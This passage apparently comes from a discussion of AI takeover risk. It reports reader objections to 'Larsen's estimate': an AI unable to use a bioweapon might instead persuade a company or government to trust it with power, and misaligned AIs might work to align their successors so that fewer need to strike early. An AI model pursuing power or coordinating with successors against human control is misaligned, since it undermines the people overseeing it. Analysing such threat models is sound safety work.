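One objection readers raised to Larsen's estimate was that an AI that couldn't use a bioweapon would try the next best method, such as persuading a company or government to trust it with power. Another was that misaligned AIs could devote far more resources than people do to aligning their successors, so fewer of them would need to strike early. The reader who made this objection thought the benefit might be only 2 or 3 points.
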